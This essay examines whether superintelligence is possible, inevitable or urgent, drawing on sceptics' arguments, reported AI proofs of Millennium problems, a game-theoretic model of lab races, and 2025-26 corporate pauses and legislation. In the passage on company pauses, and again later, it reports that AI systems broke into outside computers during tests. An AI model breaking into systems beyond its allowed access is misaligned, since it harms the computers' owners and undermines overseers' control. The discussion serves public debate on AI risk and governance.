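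François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not cope well, and children who grow up without human contact don't develop ordinary human abilities. In his view, most of what people can do comes from outside the brain, from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. He added that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it advances at a roughly steady rate while using exponentially more people and money.

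Chollet is right that surroundings matter, but they can be necessary without being the only limit. A chimpanzee in a human home with a shelf of textbooks will not learn algebra. Brains matter even in the same environment, and a better brain might learn more from the same library. Machines also don't have to build a civilisation from nothing, because their makers train them on much of what humans have written.

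Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But most possible problems, such as guessing the next digit in a random string, have no pattern. The problems people care about do have patterns, which is why some people are better than others at solving many of them. Chollet's strongest argument is his observation about science. Like most of Cegłowski's objections, though, it counts against an intelligence explosion but doesn't rule out machines slowly passing the human level.

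### A proof that learning cannot get there

In 2019 Russell complained that the sceptics "have not even tried to explain why superintelligent AI systems will never be developed". That was a little unfair to Kelly and Chollet, and it is no longer true of the sceptics in general. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove mathematically that nobody can in practice create human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data. They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but argue that finding the right program is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, adding one to n doubles the work, and at n = 300 the task takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

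The proof imagines an engineer who has perfect data and may use any learning method she likes. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Define her task. A source supplies examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as a person might noticeably more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They set the bar low on purpose, so that failing to clear it would be decisive.
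2. Take another task that complexity theorists already have strong reason to think intractable. A source supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
3. Suppose the engineer has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviour, then try the program it finds on fresh examples. If the program clearly beats the coin, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
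4. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore be a fast method for the labelling task. Through that task it would also solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that no method can do this, even with the help of random choices.
5. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

The third step is flawed because it requires the engineer's method to work on arbitrary strings, when she only needs it to work on human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) makes this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof is a worst-case analysis over every source of examples that a computer could sample quickly. Human behaviour is one such source, but it has a great deal of structure and may look nothing like the worst case.

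If we replace situations with photographs, and behaviour with the labels "cat" and "dog", the same five steps would prove that no machine can feasibly learn to tell cats from dogs. Ordinary phones do this every day. The steps go wrong because they treat a photograph of a cat as an arbitrary string of bits, which it isn't.

Guerzhoy describes two barriers to repairing the proof. First, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour itself is a hard case, and nobody has such a definition. Second, every real learning system has inductive biases, meaning it finds some kinds of pattern more readily than others. A system whose biases suit human language might learn quickly from text but fail completely on random strings. He adds that restricting the proof to a subset of the data also faces a barrier.

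A defender of the proof could correctly answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be an easy case either. Guerzhoy's objection doesn't establish that learning will succeed, so that remains a question for experiment. The claim that language models in particular cannot succeed also has to be tested by experiment, since it concerns one method and not what is possible.

Even a repaired proof would cover only the formal task of acting as a person might. If imitating people turned out to be intractable, machines might still exceed them at most tasks by other means. A chess program, for example, beats the world champion by playing moves no person would find.

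### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced results on two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a million-dollar prize for each problem, and mathematicians had solved only one before that year.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can. An internal system produced the proof, which describes a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

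International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A machine has therefore checked the proof, but the check OpenAI announced was its own, and outsiders still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the real problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the matter as settled, though not without controversy. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) was more careful, saying that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

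The other problem is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. If he was right, mathematicians can say much more precisely how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code.

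On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that this proof and the statement it proves are correct, though news reports disagree about whether anyone has verified it. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement, which rules out a proof of something easier. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Several checking programs in different languages accepted the file, including two whose makers have formally proved, relative to set theory, that the programs cannot accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that a public log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT shows no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard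 axioms.

The communities list Lean's official kernel, the core program that checks proofs, among the checkers that had examined the file, but according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the kernel's second pass over the whole file was still running on 22 November. This small discrepancy matters little because independent checkers had already accepted the whole file by then.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance". It doesn't declare the problem solved, and says that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. According to unwire.hk, the prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. International Business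 Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human fully understands the proof yet.

The reports conflict mostly because they were published on different dates and use "verified" to mean different things. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) called the proof unverified because it covered the announcement, before the certification. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still treated verification as pending in December, when only the prize body's own process remained. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* is about an earlier, more modest paper by Claude on the distribution of primes.

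Researchers have less confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof than in the Riemann proof, according to the BBC, as relayed by Globes in *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute still referred to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem had been settled.

### What the proofs say about machines in general

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that mathematical ability can exceed that of the best humans. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 160 years, and none had proved it without such a machine. AlphaGo had already beaten the best human players at Go, but a proof of this kind takes far more varied reasoning. Anyone who believes that machines cannot surpass humans at serious intellectual work now has to explain this result.

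Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and by his account Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean check certifies that the proof is valid, but not who thought of which step. For that, readers have to rely on Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

It is even harder to decide who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and says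 he got no answer. If the central ideas came from the two mathematicians, the result shows less about what the machine can do by itself.

Even if the machines deserve nearly all the credit for both proofs, they would be superhuman at some of the hardest mathematics, while a superintelligence has to be far better than us at nearly everything. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because they can check their answers with little effort. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on Navier–Stokes, roughly as much text as a million books, and nearly all of it could be wrong as long as one argument passed the final check. There is no such check for a peace treaty or a school curriculum, where the results take years to come in and people then disagree about whether they were good.

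Kelly could also say that he predicted this. He expected machines with new modes of thinking for specific jobs, far beyond us in some ways and behind us in others, and a system that proves theorems nobody understands fits that description well. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering. Her point is about whether the proof counts as mathematics, but the comparison also applies here, because reaching the summit faster than any climber doesn't show that a helicopter can do the other things a climber can.

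But comparing the machines to helicopters may make them look too narrow. Helicopters are designed only to fly, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and drafts letters. According to Globes, Clay's president, Martin Bridson, thinks people should no longer underrate machines' raw intellectual ability relative to humans', and he calls mathematics the canary in the coal mine. He may be right that other fields will follow. How soon they do will depend partly on how quickly a machine working in them can detect its mistakes.

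## Whether people could stop or choose not to build it

Even if machines far above the human level are possible, people could decide not to build them. Harris thinks this won't happen because there is "no brake to pull". He could mean that nobody can slow the work down, or that nobody can stop it for good. The inevitability argument depends only on the second claim, since a slowdown would merely delay the outcome.

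### The case that nobody can stop

The simplest reason to doubt that people could stop is that intelligence is so useful. A drug company with a thousand tireless machine chemists would beat one without them, and an army with machine strategists might beat one without them. So each company and country has a reason to carry on, even if it would prefer everyone to stop. In 1993 Vernor Vinge concluded that a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes him in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* and mostly agrees. Smith thinks that sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down but never halt it. If an intelligence explosion would otherwise come in 2032, he reckons that halving the pace would delay it until 2037.

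Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, a strong form of technological determinism. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. Their conclusion concerns machines that replace human workers in virtually every job, which is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence. But the same reasoning would apply to superintelligence, because a system that outdid every worker would be worth even more.

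People who think new technology is inevitable draw much of their evidence from simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. Civilisations converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet when they met, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, also concludes from simultaneous invention that if we could replay history, the same inventions would probably appear in a similar order. He can believe this and still doubt that superintelligence is coming, because an invention can be inevitable only if it is possible.

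Barnett and colleagues also address the obvious counterexamples. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job for about the same price. In their view, nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else does what they do, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. US attempts to control strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because any country that went without it would soon fall far behind.

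### What simultaneous invention leaves open

If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone, Elisha Gray would presumably have sold it instead. Similarly, if a single AI company stops work, its rivals will probably carry on. A treaty could cover the rivals as well, and the telephone's history doesn't show that such a treaty would fail, because no country was trying to ban the telephone.

Demand doesn't always bring an invention quickly. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. If economic forces were as strong as determinists suppose, someone should have started sooner.

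Civilisations have also converged less than it may seem. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figurines, but the Aztecs had no carts. *Are technologies inevitable* argues that such differences are to be expected, because people try only a few of the enormous number of ways to combine techniques, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. It concedes that this may matter little if only a small part of what is possible is useful. That concession matters here because intelligence is useful almost whatever else a society has invented. Judging by this history, people may have more choice about what kind of AI they get than about whether they get any.

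In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Kulveit objects that determinism leaves out the possibility that humanity could become better coordinated. He admits that humanity isn't very coordinated at present. But international inspections, for example, did not exist until people set them up, so past failures of control don't determine what later institutions can do.

Most of the failures that Mechanize lists were also attempts to contain something that already worked. Restrictions on encryption, for example, fail once one copy of the software gets out. Training the most capable AI systems takes vast data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so inspectors would have something to look for. This advantage will shrink if researchers find ways to train them with far fewer chips, and it won't help once someone has published a finished system for others to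 copy, so it is easier to stop superintelligence before the first one is built.

Nuclear weapons are harder to interpret. Nine countries have them, although many more could have built them, and Grace counts this limited spread as impressive coordination. That makes sense if the danger grows with the number of owners. But if a single superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, a system of control that let even one country build it would have failed.

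### The record of restraint

Grace argues more broadly that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, declared a moratorium in the 1970s and then agreed on rules that prohibited some experiments. Her other examples include fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and nuclear power.

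The list shows that people have held back technologies before. But most of its entries are delays or partial restrictions, which determinists can accept, and few of the technologies would have given their owner a decisive advantage over a rival. Human cloning and biological weapons are better tests, because many countries tried to ban them altogether.

**Human cloning.** Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the only lamb produced from 277 reconstructed eggs. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people. There is no binding worldwide treaty, only a 2005 UN General Assembly declaration, and the United States has no federal ban. Still, thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Editing the genes of human embryos is a different technique under a similar taboo, and a court sent the Chinese scientist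 He Jiankui to prison after embryos he had edited became babies.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. This seems right. A country that cloned its best physicist would have to wait about twenty-five years for the clone to grow up and train, and the clone might not want to be a physicist. Cloning would also be dangerous for the child, and most people who want children have other ways to have them. So the case shows that, even without a world government, people can refuse for a generation to do something feasible, but not that they could refuse something that promised a large profit next year.

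Bans on cloning people didn't stop related research. In 2013 scientists in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys. Each success left less to discover for anyone who wanted to clone a person. A ban on superintelligence that allowed all other AI research would have the same weakness, because it would have to hold while superintelligence became easier to build every year.

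President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons unreliable and the country already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which produced weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

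In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. By then Boris Yeltsin had become the first leader in Moscow to admit that the military was responsible, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

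Sceptics about bans can fairly say that a great power cheated on a huge scale under the most ambitious ban of its time, and that suspicion, a deadly accident and defectors were not enough to stop the cheating quickly. Supporters can reply that the ban was still better than nothing, because the United States did not restart its own weapons programme in response and no country has used such weapons in a major war since.

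A secret stock of smallpox does little harm until somebody uses it or lets it out, but a secret superintelligence might cause the disaster as soon as it was running. On the other hand, a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. Mistrust may have mattered as much as the lack of inspectors. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had given up their biological weapons.

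### A game for two labs

The effect of mistrust is easier to see in a simple game. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Any racing also brings a disaster with probability p, which costs both labs 20. Racing therefore costs each of them 20p on average, whoever does it. One lab's expected payoffs are:

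| | The other lab pauses | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 3 | 1 − 20p |
| This lab races | 4 − 20p | 2 − 20p |

If there is no risk of disaster, each lab gets 1 more by racing, whatever the other lab does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say nothing can stop the race.

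If the other lab pauses, pausing is better when 3 is greater than 4 − 20p, which happens once p, the chance of disaster, rises above 0.05. Mutual pausing is then stable, because neither lab can gain by racing alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because a lab whose rival is racing faces the risk of disaster anyway and gains an extra 1 by racing too. Even at a 50% chance of disaster, two labs that each expect the other to race will both race.

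Whether a lab should pause therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If it puts that probability at q and the chance of disaster at p, pausing is better when q is greater than 1/(20p). At a 10% chance of disaster, the lab needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will pause. At a 20% chance, it needs to be more than 25% confident. Inspections can change a lab's decision without changing anyone's values. A lab that sees a 10% chance of disaster and a 40% chance that its rival will pause will race, but if inspections raise the second figure to 60%, it will pause.

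Disagreement about the danger also makes a pause harder. Suppose one lab thinks the race has a 2% chance of ending in disaster and another thinks the chance is 20%. The first lab will race whatever the other does. The second knows this, so it will race too, despite the risk it sees. More labs make a pause less likely. If a lab has five rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all of them pause is about 59%. With ten rivals it is about 35%, which would be too low to justify pausing at a 10% risk of disaster.

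The numbers are invented, and changing them moves the threshold a lot. In a game Grace describes, a player loses 1 by building a powerful AI, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, and each player loses 10 in a disaster. Mutual restraint is then stable only if the chance of disaster is above 45%, rather than 5%. Above 90%, neither player should build even if the other does.

The game also assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If two racing labs cut more corners than one, so that the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 20% when the second one joins, the second lab gains 1 by racing but loses 2 in expected damage, so it should stay out. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The best choice in that model is to put everything into safety, even when unsafe AI has only a 7% chance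 of causing doom and the opponent puts everything into speed. Her models are rough, as she admits, but they show that a rival's decision to race doesn't by itself make racing the best choice.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including Russell and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement isn't binding, but a prohibition with conditions for lifting it is easier to defend than a permanent one.

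Less than a year later, two leading companies stopped some of their work after their systems broke into outside computers during tests. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments.

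So a company can pause, at least briefly, when its own systems alarm it. But these pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI went ahead with its largest run when the August hold ended. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for years while its rivals caught up.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-lab game predicts that a lab will do this if it expects its rival to race, though critics may call it a betrayal. The reversal also shows that a one-sided promise offers little assurance once keeping it would put the lab at a disadvantage.

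Many people inside the companies would like outside help. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees, from every leading American AI company, signed an open letter about pacing the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced work. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed them. The signatories wanted the means to carry out a pause rather than an immediate pause, which is sensible if lack of trust is the main obstacle. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a remark by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that some AI builders want an external force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own, as we would expect if they are racing each other.

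In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, an essay on Smith's blog, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed. But agreeing is easy, and each of them could agree sincerely and still wait for the others to slow down first.

On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Outside auditors could help rivals trust one another, but only if the rivals can learn what the auditors find.

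### What governments did

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, adds that companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. These measures at least address Vinge's objection that a ban only means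 someone else will build the machines.

The definition of superintelligence in Senator Sanders's bill to ban it is a weak point. In the sponsors' announcement, a superintelligence exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary of the bill in which the definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That would cover human-level AI and perhaps some systems already on sale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. A narrower definition would avoid this problem, but regulators would then have to recognise a superintelligence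 before anyone had finished building it.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. After the November elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and a president who opposed it could still veto it.

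No American law would be enough without China's cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would hold talks by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides had agreed by 10 November to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that day that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they would go on competing.

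These measures do not limit what either country may build, but they could still be useful. Shared tests would give both governments a similar idea of p, and a working alert channel would give each some reason to believe the other. Arms control has often started with less. However, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable

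On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. Yet he also wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". The most natural reading is that he thinks people can still choose how it arrives and who stays in charge, but not whether it arrives.

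Wang pointed to Meta's record, including a delay of several months to its Muse model and Mark Zuckerberg's call for all labs to spend most of their computing power on customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, replied that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian would stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. His criticism is fair, since someone who runs one of the labs on a path he says is not inevitable can be expected to say what he would do differently.

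James O'Sullivan, in his Noema essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), argues more generally that talk of inevitability serves the people who profit from it. If the machines are coming whatever anyone does, there is no point in asking whether a company should build them, and voters can only argue about the details. Mechanize is a good example. Its founders argue that full automation is both inevitable and desirable, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Drago sums up their message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them".

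The charge fits other people less well. Harris uses inevitability to frighten his audience, not to sell them anything, and several executives who profit from AI have called for it to slow down. A motive also doesn't show that an argument is wrong. Whether Barnett and his colleagues are right about the telephone doesn't depend on what business they are in.

O'Sullivan's worry is most convincing when applied to what people expect of each other, because the claim that nobody will stop can become true when enough people believe it. In the two-lab game with a 10% risk, a lab that is 60% confident that its rival will pause also pauses. If a year of hearing that nobody can stop lowers its confidence to 40%, it races, which gives its rival a reason to race too, even though the technology hasn't changed.

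### "Inevitable if nobody acts"

Superintelligence is not inevitable as long as the people building it could still stop. Many developers are working on it, and each earns money by continuing. That makes superintelligence much more likely, and one careful developer can't prevent it by stopping alone, but the developers could still prevent it if they all stopped.

Chalmers's argument allows for a successful ban, because his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, or conditions that would prevent superintelligence. Harris's argument depends on the stronger claim that no ban could succeed. History doesn't establish that claim, but it gives little reason to expect a ban to succeed, since no group of rival powers has ever permanently given up a technology that all of them expected to be decisive.

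A permanent ban would also have to work every year, since a builder needs to succeed only once. If a ban had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. Smith may well be right, then, that people can't hold superintelligence off for ever. But the signatories of the October 2025 statement asked only for a prohibition until superintelligence could be built safely. If that took 20 years, the same ban would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting long enough.

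## Whether a distant danger can be left for later

Even if people are likely to build superintelligence eventually, it may be so far off that nobody needs to prepare for it yet. Someone who takes this view can accept that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, and still think people should wait to worry until there is something definite to work on.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People may colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and overpopulation might then be a serious problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He added that evil AI might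 be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to do anything useful about it.

Ng was explaining why he didn't work on the problem himself, and he may still have thought that other people should. But his comparison to overpopulation on Mars suggests that nobody should, because it would be silly for anyone to work on that today. Readers of the online forum LessWrong disagreed about this in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). One said Ng had only admitted, accurately, that he saw no productive way to work on the problem. Another replied that someone who picks such an absurd example presumably thinks the worry is ridiculous too.

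Ng was less ambiguous in a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, where he applied the Mars comparison to worrying about the problem as well as working on it. He also said that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom", which is a claim about what other people should do. Harris attributes the Mars comparison to an unnamed researcher and makes it about "AI safety". That is a broader subject, since someone could think evil superintelligence is a phantom and still want self-driving cars to be safe.

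In 2023, after many AI researchers signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, Ng said that he respected many of them but still didn't see how AI could cause extinction, and he asked for thoughtful people to discuss the question with. This doubt differs from the one about Mars because it would remain even if superintelligence were due next year.

Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars combines two claims, that the danger is remote and that nothing useful can be done about it yet. Both are true of Martian overpopulation, partly because a colony would take generations to fill up and the colonists could build more housing when rooms became scarce. Waiting is sensible in that case because the warning would come long before the harm, but the comparison gives no reason to think that superintelligence would arrive with as much warning.

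### Dinosaur paddocks and bans

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport uses dinosaurs as his example instead of Mars. If a speaker at a bioethics conference spent an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, the audience would interrupt to ask why he thought anyone could clone one. Newport complains that Yudkowsky likewise skips to the problem of containing superintelligence without first showing that anyone could build it. He says he will start worrying about dinosaur paddocks "once you convince me we're actually close to cloning dinosaurs".

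Newport's argument is better than the Mars comparison in one respect, because he says what would change his mind. He wanted evidence that AI systems were close to building better systems on their own, and pointed out that the best coding models struggled to write anything beyond simple demonstrations. That observation was soon out of date. By 2026, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic could break into outside computers during tests. Newport could still say that his demand has not been met, since breaking into a computer is not the same as building a better AI system, but he would need a different example of what the models can't do.

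A commenter on Newport's post, who works on AI safety but doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, changed the story. Suppose tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars to clone a Tyrannosaurus. Enthusiasts expect one in 5 years, sceptics expect one in 15, and some founders of the field warn that it could wipe out humanity. In that case, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. This version is closer to the real situation in AI, though it assumes wide agreement that the cloning will work. Another commenter objected that experts had also expected self-driving cars to be everywhere by the 2020s.

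Newport's demand that the danger be close also depends on a safe paddock being quick to build. If cloning takes 10 years and the paddock takes 15, anyone who waits for proof that cloning is close will not finish the paddock before the animal arrives.

In debates about regulation, the same thought becomes the claim that nobody can ban what doesn't exist, but countries have often done so. They banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. The claim is more convincing as an objection about definitions. Everybody knows what a cloned child is, but lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have to describe a machine that nobody has seen.

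### Asteroids and aliens

Russell replies to Ng with an analogy. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build. When to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives.

Russell also thinks Ng's example of overpopulation on Mars is the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to send billions of people there, whereas companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. A better comparison, he says, would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived. A colony would have to succeed before it became overpopulated, but a lack of air would kill the first settlers within minutes. Russell's comparison therefore assumes that trouble would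 begin as soon as the machines arrived, and Ng's assumes that it would begin much later. Neither comparison is evidence of when it would begin.

Harris borrows another comparison from Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends a message saying that it will arrive in 50 years and that people should get ready. Harris thinks we would feel more urgency about this than we do about AI. In Russell's *Human Compatible*, as Time describes it, the aliens say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. The historian Yuval Noah Harari shortened the wait to five years, according to Fortune (2023). His version doesn't depend on the aliens being hostile, because they might be nice, and might even cure cancer, but people would still be terrified of losing control of the world.

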